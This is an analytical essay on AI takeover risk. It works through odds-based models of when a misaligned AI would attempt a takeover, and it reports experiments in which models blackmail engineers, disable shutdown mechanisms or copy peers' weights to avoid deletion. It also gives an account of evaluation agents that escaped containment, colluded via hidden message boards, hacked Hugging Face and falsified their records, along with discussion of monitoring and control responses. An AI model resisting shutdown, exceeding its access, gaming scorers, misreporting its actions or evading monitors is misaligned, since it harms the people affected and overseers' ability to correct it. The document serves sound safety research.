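An AI might even accept its own shutdown if it expected a later AI to share its goals. Suppose its replacement is certain, its successor will have a 40% chance of taking over, and k is the chance that the successor wants the same things. Suppose also that a failed attempt would alert the developer, who would then make sure that the successor did not share those goals. The AI acts now only if

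2% > k × 40%,

k < 5%.

A one-in-twenty chance that a successor will share its goals is therefore enough to make the AI wait. It might reasonably put the chance at 5% or more if it doesn't know how training produces goals and its developer tends to reuse data and methods, even without evidence that training produces the same goals each time.

The result depends on the developer responding to a failed attempt. If the developer would change nothing, the AI could take its 2% chance without hurting its successor's chances, so it would have no reason to wait. A developer who would respond well to a failed attempt is therefore less likely to see one, at least from an AI that expects like-minded successors.

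Redwood Research gives several reasons to doubt that an early AI could rely on its successors. Many misaligned AIs might care about themselves, in which case a successor that also cared about itself would be no use to them. If AIs' goals come from something like a random draw, two AIs will rarely share them. The early AI could try to influence its successor's training, but it would have to shape the successor's goals in secret, a task its developer had failed at even when working openly. It also might not know its own goals well enough to pass them on. It could hope that a successor with different goals would reward it for its help, but the two could not agree on terms beforehand, so Redwood thinks the early AI would generally do better to trade with humans.

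Redwood also suggests that developers could change major elements of training, such as the data, between successive models. That would make it harder for the models to work together. By the arithmetic above, it would also make a weak AI more likely to gamble, since no later model would carry on its goals. Developers who do this should prepare for more early attempts.

This argument is in some tension with the common claim that developers will probably fail to give AIs safe values. If similar training reliably produces similar goals, AI goals are not random, and developers may find it easier to instill the goals they want. The tension is mild, though, because an AI can think random goals are by far the most likely and still see a 5% chance that similar training produces similar goals.

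### How models respond to threatened replacement

In the best-known experiment on this question, Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model could either accept its replacement or blackmail the engineer. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios with 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

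In a more extreme version, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let a company executive die. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived". It said it had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments would usually offer them other options.

That choice explains much of the result. The models would be replaced if they did nothing, so cooperating was worth no more to them than trying blackmail and failing. Under Carlsmith's framework, an AI in that position that wants to continue and has no inhibitions should act on any chance of success. The high blackmail rates are evidence that the models' inhibitions were weak in that situation, but we can't tell from them what odds the same models would need if they had something to lose.

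Google DeepMind researchers raised a different objection in March 2026, which Kahn summarises. They found that the prompts in earlier experiments often stressed the importance of achieving the model's goal. Without such language, the risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing, and businesses rarely write such prompts. *SchemeArena* (2026) also points to goals as the main cause. Four older models schemed in 74% to 81% of trials when given an explicit long-term goal, and adding pressure made little further difference. So these models could plan well enough to scheme, but they mostly did so when someone had given them the kind of goal that Carlsmith's framework requires.

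#### Models that protect other models

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found similar behaviour without assigning such a goal. They set their scenarios in a fictional AI company and asked one model to grade another, or to manage files on a server that held the other model's weights. If the first model followed its instructions, the company would shut down or delete the other. The researchers never told the first model to prevent this. They told it only how the two models had worked together.

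All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested protected their peers to some extent. They raised the peer's grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, behaved well only when they thought people were watching, or copied the peer's weights to another server. Kahn reports that when Gemini 3 Flash had worked well with the peer, it disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly instead, calling the shutdown "unethical". Kahn also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied weights when the team ran it in software that companies use for real agents.

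DeepMind's objection doesn't apply here, because the prompts did not emphasise any goal. But these scenarios were artificial too, and the exact rates have not replicated well. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same general pattern in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team retested Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, they also got different results, possibly because Google had altered the model.

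In the replication, the researchers also tested whether the models were showing loyalty to other AIs by replacing the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the peer. This makes the experiment poor evidence that AIs would make sacrifices for one another in a takeover. The models may be overgeneralizing what they have learned about avoiding harm, which is one of the explanations Potter and colleagues suggest.

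Models also protected themselves more when they knew of a peer. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 1% of the time when it was alone and 31% when it knew of a peer. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, a separate experiment on shutdown decisions, found that mentioning a peer raised self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. A calculation of the odds can't easily explain these jumps, since a peer's existence barely changes a model's chance of escaping shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner". At least some of this behaviour seems to depend more on the story a model is given than on its chance of success.

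### Measured attitudes to risk

If future AIs do calculate the odds, their attitude to risk will affect how good the odds must be for them to attempt a takeover. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* compares several generations of OpenAI models by having them choose between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 as worth 9.29 and GPT-5.6 as worth 9.49, which is exact risk neutrality on the researchers' scale. The researchers suspect that newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff of each option and choose the higher one. An AI that decided whether to attempt a takeover this way would accept a very slim chance of success if the prize were large enough.

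Claude Opus 5 is an exception. It valued the same gamble at 9.48 tokens when choosing for another AI, 9.10 for itself and 7.98 for a person. Its answers also changed by up to about 1.5 tokens depending on how the researchers presented the options, while the answers of three other leading models barely changed.

Telling models that their tokens would have consequences, such as extra computer chips for an AI or money for a person, generally made them more careful. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 did not change its choices.

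*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found risk aversion in all twelve models it tested. The models chose between investments with different average returns and amounts of risk. They ranked the investments consistently, but the strength of their preferences changed when the researchers moved an option to another place on the menu or added a clearly worse third option.

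Differences in method may explain why these models look more cautious than the latest OpenAI ones. Buchanan and Foster limited each answer to a single token (the smallest unit of text a model produces), so the models could not write out any reasoning. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, early OpenAI models moved closer to risk neutrality when they explained their thinking first. An AI planning a takeover would probably think at length, so its quick answers may not reliably predict what it would do.

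An AI might also take a bad gamble because it misjudges the danger, not because it likes risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates a model's judgement of how risky a situation is from its decision about what to do. It reports that risk attitudes are stable within a model but differ between models and generations. This distinction helps predict takeover attempts, because better information could deter an AI that overrates its chances but not one that knows the odds and accepts them.

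### Why small gambles reveal little about large ones

Even perfectly consistent answers to small gambles would fit very different attitudes to a takeover. Take an AI that values w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.000000001w).

An AI could have Thornley and MacAskill's utility function with a much smaller coefficient of risk aversion, so that $3 billion would give it 95% of the satisfaction it could ever have. It would value an even chance of $10 million or nothing at about $4.99 million, so it would look almost perfectly risk-neutral. Yet it would value an even chance of $1 trillion or nothing at only $693 million, though the average payoff is $500 billion. No test with prizes of up to $10 million could reliably distinguish this AI from one that is risk-neutral at every scale.

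An AI that is careful in tests could also be reckless in a takeover attempt. Hypothetical dollars do nothing for its own goals, and it may be cautious with them because it has learned that people like caution. Losing a hypothetical bet also doesn't affect it, whereas its developer might delete it after a failed takeover. Zhang and colleagues' questions about astronomically large prizes have the same limitations.

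The odds in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* differ from those of an early takeover attempt as much as the stakes do. The paper covers only even chances, while an early attempt might have a 1% or 2% chance of success. People often treat small probabilities differently from moderate ones, and models trained on human writing may do the same. The researchers call for tests with a very low chance of an extreme payoff, and they warn that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent.

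Better experiments would vary the quantities in the inequalities one at a time. Researchers could give a model an apparent opportunity to escape, then vary its chance of success, how soon the developer will replace it, whether a better opportunity is coming, and whether its successor will share its goals. A model that weighs its options should resist more as replacement gets closer, and less if it can expect better odds later or a like-minded successor. If it resists as often at 1% odds as at 50%, but acts differently when someone mentions a colleague, the inequalities are the wrong way to predict its behaviour.

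A test of whether models would attempt a takeover on a slim chance would be convincing only if they believed the opportunity was real. This gets harder to arrange as models become better at recognising tests. Researchers could answer the question for a particular model if they could read its goals and its estimate of its chances directly from its internal workings. Without that, passing up a 2% chance wouldn't show whether the model was harmless or waiting for a better chance, such as 40%.

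## Would people notice a failed attempt and act on it?

If an AI tried to take over despite a slim chance of success and failed, people would be safer only if they realised what had happened and made later attempts harder. Thornley expects people to make excuses instead, if they hear about the attempt at all.

Nobody has reported a real takeover attempt, so the best evidence comes from a less serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were pursuing a test score, not a takeover, but people still had to notice that AIs were attacking, find out why, and decide what they would give up to prevent another attack.

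### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI began the evaluation on 7 July. It gave tens of thousands of agents problems from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent must break into a practice program and retrieve hidden text. Roughly a third of the problems were accidentally impossible, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying, so the ones that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

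About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000. Some reached the internet, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which they ran code on dozens of its servers and took full control of one. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, most of the agents suddenly stopped, including those coordinating the others, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, but by then its defence faced only a minority of the original attackers.

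Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement. On 16 July it announced that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent, but it did not yet know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, six days after the lockout, when a separate group of agents was breaking into one of its research clusters. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered its part in the earlier attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

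The delay was longer than six days. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that one of its teams saw an agent in late May using a hidden message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand how significant this was. They accidentally wiped the message board while repairing the software it ran on, then restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had built another board.

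OpenAI already had monitoring systems that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on this evaluation. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is an encouraging result for the technology, but these agents were easy to monitor because they wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. An AI that was hiding its aims might reveal much less in its written reasoning.

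Some agents refused to take part, and a few argued against particular tactics, but none told a human. According to *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. This is a bad sign for plans that rely on AIs to report one another.

### What the agents were after

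METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents' attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*). Before the report came out on 26 August, the usual explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. But within four hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any problem. They had also read that the scorer would check how they got it, and they spent five more days on getting past that check, although OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include it.

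The agents' methods were more worrying than their goal. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra describes agents that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One asked for two more hours to keep trying, then gave in when a coordinating agent reminded it of its promise. Many of these agents already thought they were bound to fail, so they may have given up little. Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. At least 96 of the transcripts the investigators used contained commands that the agent clearly had not run.

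The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a smaller part in the attack, to read thousands of pages of transcripts. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. If people have to ask an AI to explain an AI attack, they may never be sure of the motive.

Since none of these agents was weighing up a takeover, the incident says little about what odds an AI would accept before attempting one.

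### Warning shot or normal accident

Cotra wrote in August that the attack was a "major warning shot" and might be the last one people get. She also wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing the attack with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, not estimating a probability. That cheating typically involved a single agent editing a test or finding an answer file. She thinks another jump of the same size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness might lead agents to hide inside the company for good. The July agents could be caught partly because they were trying to fool an automated scorer and made much less effort to fool people. Later agents may try harder to fool people, and companies may patch over the visible problems.

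*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, takes a more relaxed view. The title borrows a phrase from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex technologies inevitably have accidents, however well people run them. The paper's main example is the Morris worm of 1988, a student's program that was meant to measure the internet but disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Because the worm was a domestic accident and not an enemy attack, experts could examine it openly and prepare for worse. On this view, people should even welcome incidents like the one in July.

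The history is less comforting than that conclusion. The government-backed emergency team set up after the worm began with four part-time workers, and building a wider network of such teams took until about 2005. The think tank accepts that nobody has that long this time. Perrow, by contrast, concluded from accidents that society might redesign some technologies or give them up. Learning from failures is a good policy as long as each one is survivable, but people who fear a takeover doubt that each one would be.

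Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, denies that the system ran amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, partly agrees. He saw no sign of malicious goals but thinks "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

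Woodward's description fits the agents' goal better than their conduct. They were told to use a specific weakness in a practice program, and some recognised that they had gone outside their instructions. When Woodward spoke, people still believed the agents had just gone looking for answers, and the investigators had not yet reported the falsified records. But he is right on the point that matters most for politics, which is that nobody can truthfully tell a government that these AIs tried to seize power.

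### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It locked away the weights of the unreleased model responsible for most of the activity. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused its latest models' reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

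The company now required monitoring for all training and evaluation that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. After the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that nothing was wrong.

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the July attack, and the other was early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. The company might have tightened its security for Astra even if the agents had never left their test environment. The attack probably caused the first emergency halt, but nobody can say how much it contributed to the August pause.

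A second failure soon tested the new safeguards. On 20 September a model in training that was not supposed to have live internet access contacted a public chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

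OpenAI stopped that run and then extended the pause to all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools. Condon (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. The pause ended on 1 October.

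The two failures allow a rough comparison of OpenAI's monitoring before and after its new rules. OpenAI's alarm came eleven days after the agents regained internet access in July, whereas in September it took a quarter of an hour. The new rules may not explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI was already watching many of its training runs before July. The slow part in September was stopping the model, and the next round of changes dealt with that. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that is designed to stop the output if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic rule decides to intervene, and for most of July nobody at OpenAI knew there was a decision to make.

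OpenAI also adopted safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment.

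OpenAI acknowledged, in a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that the safety case in force in September relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model could in fact reach the internet.

OpenAI's stronger isolation and wider monitoring also hinder patient misaligned models, but its training of models to stop safely when a task is impossible may not.

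### What happened outside OpenAI

The attack had clear effects in Congress and weaker ones on policy. The table separates responses that people explicitly tied to the attack from events that merely happened after it.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Connection with the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,386 employees of AI companies ask the US government to build the means to slow AI development | Came a week after OpenAI's disclosure; some signatories later cited the attack |
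| 30 July | Anthropic reports three intrusions by its own models, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs | Prompted by the attack, according to 80,000 Hours |
| 10 August | 30 House Democrats send OpenAI 23 questions | Direct response |
| 27 August | More than 100 companies sign a pledge on defence against AI cyberattacks, with no binding commitments | Prompted by the attack, according to 80,000 Hours |
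| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence | Cites the attack |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation into OpenAI | Direct response |
| Late September | Presidents Trump and Xi agree to share information on AI dangers | No stated connection |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's second pause | Followed a separate incident |

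A letter of inquiry, an investigation and an announced bill put pressure on a company without obliging it to stop anything. In September, President Trump ruled out imposing such an obligation, telling reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" and that critics wanted to stop its progress because it was leading China.

The attack's effect on public opinion is harder to trace. In a YouGov poll on 14 September, half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. Without a matching figure from before July, the poll doesn't show how many people the attack persuaded, and the many other news stories about AI could also have changed people's opinions.

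The same caution applies to the doubts inside the companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. The employees were reacting to newer models that had proved hard to control in internal tests, so what happened in July may have made them readier to worry without causing their doubts. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

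### How the expected excuses fared

#### The motive was unclear

Experts disagreed about whether the agents had gone rogue. Their doubts were reasonable because the agents were not after power, so their disagreement is poor evidence that people would explain away a real takeover attempt. It took more than a month to correct a basic mistake about why the attack had happened, even with outside investigators and agents that wrote down their reasoning, and that delay is better evidence. An AI that had prepared an innocent explanation could keep the argument going for much longer.

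#### The company kept it quiet

OpenAI was more open than Thornley predicted. It disclosed its role within two days of the alarm, and later published a detailed technical account that no law required. But the victim had already made the attack public, and OpenAI controlled what it released afterwards. At a press event two days after the disclosure, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about what had happened, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) points out that a full description took three weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

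Other incidents support the prediction more strongly. In May and June, OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki, using it as another message board. Independent researchers revealed this in September. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face, though it said the agents at RubyGems had carried out only "benign tasks". In June, an agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site, and the authorities heard about it in September. People had no chance to act on any of these warnings before the larger attack.

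In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This arrangement should make secrecy harder, but OpenAI offered it voluntarily. METR wants investigators to have broader access, including permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

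#### Stopping would cost too much

The incident supports this point most clearly. OpenAI did accept extra monitoring, delays and engineering work. But its two pauses totaled less than four weeks, under a quarter of the time METR's time horizons now take to double, and they didn't bind any other company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work but neither was stopping.

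On 1 September, six days after its full account of the attack, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, and set out the safeguards under which it would release the model. Days later, the company explained how it was using AI to speed up its research, while its chief scientist hoped that the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On 30 November, Sam Altman and Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", though they also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

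Companies also face a legal risk if they slow down together. When Altman supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies to slow development, his support helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. Investors complained that the leading companies were using talk of a slowdown to shut out competitors. Because a company that stops alone may lose its lead, and companies that agree to stop together may be sued, governments are the obvious bodies to organise a pause.

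#### One company was to blame

Anthropic came close to this argument in August, when it said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than three weeks earlier, it had disclosed three intrusions by its own models, which it attributed to an outside evaluator's mistake. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then found 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of its 122 test runs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* notes that Meta disclosed an incident too. METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers breaking out of tests, faking results or otherwise acting against their users' intentions.

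By the end of August the excuse was becoming less convincing. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that no lab had a robust solution and that people should "act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us". Politicians have been slower to see the incident as a problem for every lab. The House letter and the Senate investigation were directed at OpenAI, although the proposed ban on superintelligence would apply to everyone.

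### What the case suggests about c

In the two-stage model, c is the chance that people catch a failed attempt and act on it. For that to happen, somebody has to detect the attempt, people who can act have to hear about it, and their response has to hinder other AIs as well as the one that failed. In July, some of these steps went better than others.

Detection depended heavily on the agents having attacked an outsider. Suppose that half of all failed attempts harm someone outside the company who reports them, and that the developer detects and discloses a fifth of the rest. People then learn about 60% of failures. If they act effectively on half of those, c is 30%. With the model's other numbers unchanged, an early attempt then lowers the total risk if its chance of success is below about 7.9%. If every attempt stayed inside the company, c would be 10% and the limit would fall to 2.8%.

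The breadth of the response matters as much. In the original example, a response cut the later risk from 30% to 10%, and with c at 50% the limit was 12.5%. Suppose instead that only the company responsible changes its practices, and that it accounts for a quarter of the later risk and removes two thirds of its own share. The later risk then falls only to 25%, and the limit drops to about 3.4%. OpenAI's response after July looks more like this narrow response than the broad one, at least until other companies or a government adopt similar rules.

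The attack makes the lowest estimates of c hard to defend for attempts that affect the outside world. Nobody died, and Hugging Face lost only some credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, with its public models unharmed as far as it could tell. Yet the incident led to an emergency halt, expensive new monitoring and questions in both houses of Congress. Thornley's worry that only near misses would get a reaction was too pessimistic about small reactions, but it may still be right about large ones, since nothing so far has produced a binding international agreement or a long halt to frontier training.

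A single case isn't enough to determine c. Of the four OpenAI incidents between May and July described above, the public learned of the company's part promptly in only one, but none of the four was an attempted takeover, and the count leaves out any incidents that nobody has discovered. The attack may also have made people look harder for others, in which case c was lower before July than it is now.

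If people could prove that an AI had tried to seize power, they would have a much stronger reason to act than they had in July, as Greenblatt argued in the debate with Thornley. But an AI trying to seize power would also have more reason to stay hidden, and its best starting point would be its own developer's network. The break-in at OpenAI's research cluster between 13 and 19 July resembles the first step of Cotra's scenario more closely than the attack on Hugging Face does. The investigators' remit did not cover the break-in, and by mid-September nobody independent of OpenAI had published an account of it.

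## How the remaining margin is estimated

The July attack gives some evidence about c, the chance that people catch a failed takeover attempt and act on it. It gives much less evidence about R, the later risk of takeover if they learn nothing. Earlier examples set R at 30% only for illustration, and whether an early attempt helps depends heavily on R.

One approach would be to measure the safety margin directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has a formula for something close to its opposite, the "capability-control gap":

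G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

The first term stands for what AI systems can do at time t, and the second for people's combined ability to understand, monitor, limit and interrupt them. If AI abilities grow faster than human control, the gap widens. But neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap. People may also still have enough control as the gap widens, and a constant gap may already be unsafe.

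People therefore tend to estimate P(doom) instead, which covers future AI systems as well as present ones. Someone can think the margin is wide today and still have a high P(doom). One systematic way to estimate it is to list all the steps a disaster requires and multiply their probabilities. The other is to list the ways humanity could survive and multiply the chances that each one fails.

### Multiplying the steps to disaster

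Carlsmith (2021) made a well-known calculation of the first kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He estimated how likely six statements were to hold by 2070, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true.

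| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
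| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he might add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Companies already sell agents that can complete software tasks that take more than a day, so a reader in 2026 might treat the first two premises as nearly certain. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises the product to 9.9%.

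The fourth and fifth premises describe something like a contest. Carlsmith originally estimated a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI systems would do more than $1 trillion of damage, and a 60% chance that people would then stop them short of permanent control. That makes a contained disaster (8.1%) more likely than a lost struggle (5.4%). He also expected smaller warning shots before then, and he didn't give the fourth premise a higher probability partly because people might respond to them.

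Multiplying the probabilities makes the result very sensitive to small changes in them. If each of the first five premises were ten percentage points more likely, the product would be 12.0%, and if each were ten points less likely, it would be 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

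The estimate also depends on the number of premises. Someone reluctant to give any premise a probability above 80% will get at most 51% from an argument with three premises and 26% from one with six, even if both describe the same disaster. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by condensing his case into three premises, and again got about 5%. But this is a weak check, because he had tried to keep the two sets of numbers consistent.

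### Multiplying the ways survival could fail

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four "survival stories" and give reasons to doubt each one:

- In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. The talent and money going into AI, and the prospect of AI improving itself, count against this.
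- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. The whole world would have to agree, although each country would gain by carrying on.
- In the alignment story, extremely powerful AIs exist but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. They might still come into conflict with people over resources, or because people try to control them.
- In the oversight story, some AIs do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. Safety would have to be almost perfect for a very long time.

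The stories work like a series of coin tosses. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity has to toss the next one, and only four tails in a row bring destruction. The coins can be biased, so

P(doom) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄,

where each f is the chance that a story fails, given that all the earlier ones have failed. If every f is 50%, P(doom) is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If every f is 90%, it is about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary people.

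| | Technical plateau fails | Ban fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each story nine times the chance of success that the pessimist does, but has a P(doom) about 6,600 times smaller. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is too confident, given the difficulties each story faces. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 50% chance must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 90% to keep P(doom) at 5% or below.

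Cappelen and colleagues' estimates cover a few thousand years, which makes lasting success for oversight much less likely. If AIs had a constant 0.1% chance each year of getting past oversight and destroying humanity, the total risk would be about 5% after 50 years but 63% after 1,000. People might use AI to improve oversight over time, which would lower the yearly risk. They answer that new AI abilities would keep creating periods in which safety lagged behind, and that enough of those periods would add up to a high risk.

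A failed takeover attempt would affect this calculation through the chance of a ban, because they consider accidents one of the most plausible routes to a ban. They imagine an AI that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody intervenes to halt development, and a later AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that safety researchers should put more work into "accident leveraging", or making it more likely that an accident leads to a ban. They would also hold the whole industry responsible instead of a few bad actors. They don't propose causing accidents, and they accept that preventing a particular accident may still be right.

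Their model can supply the numbers the two-stage model needs. Suppose a failed takeover attempt would, on average, raise the chance of a ban from 20% to 50%. For the believer in alignment, P(doom) would then fall from 21.6% to 13.5%, and a chance of up to about 9.4% that the attempt succeeded would be worth accepting. For the strong optimist, who already expects a ban if one is needed, hardly any risk would be worth accepting.

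### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Both methods leave things out, and in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the omissions bias the two results in opposite directions. A chain of steps describes only some routes to disaster, and any others would add to the estimated risk, so the result is a lower bound. Carlsmith said the same of his own estimate. A list of survival stories may miss some way of surviving, which would reduce the estimated risk, so that result is an upper bound. Dung suggests making both calculations. If someone's lower bound came out above their upper bound, at least one would have to be wrong.

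Dung's example of a neglected story is a world with many superhuman AIs, some of them entirely outside human control. Humanity survives only because the other AIs would stop any AI that tried to take over. Cappelen and colleagues had counted such worlds as oversight. Dung objects that counting them this way doesn't help if people never considered such worlds when they estimated how likely oversight was to work.

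Lists of disasters have the same weakness. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides the ways AI could lead to the deaths of almost everyone into five categories, based on who intended the deaths: nobody, a state, another institution, an individual or an AI. These categories cover every case, but someone estimating their probabilities could still overlook many of the scenarios within them.

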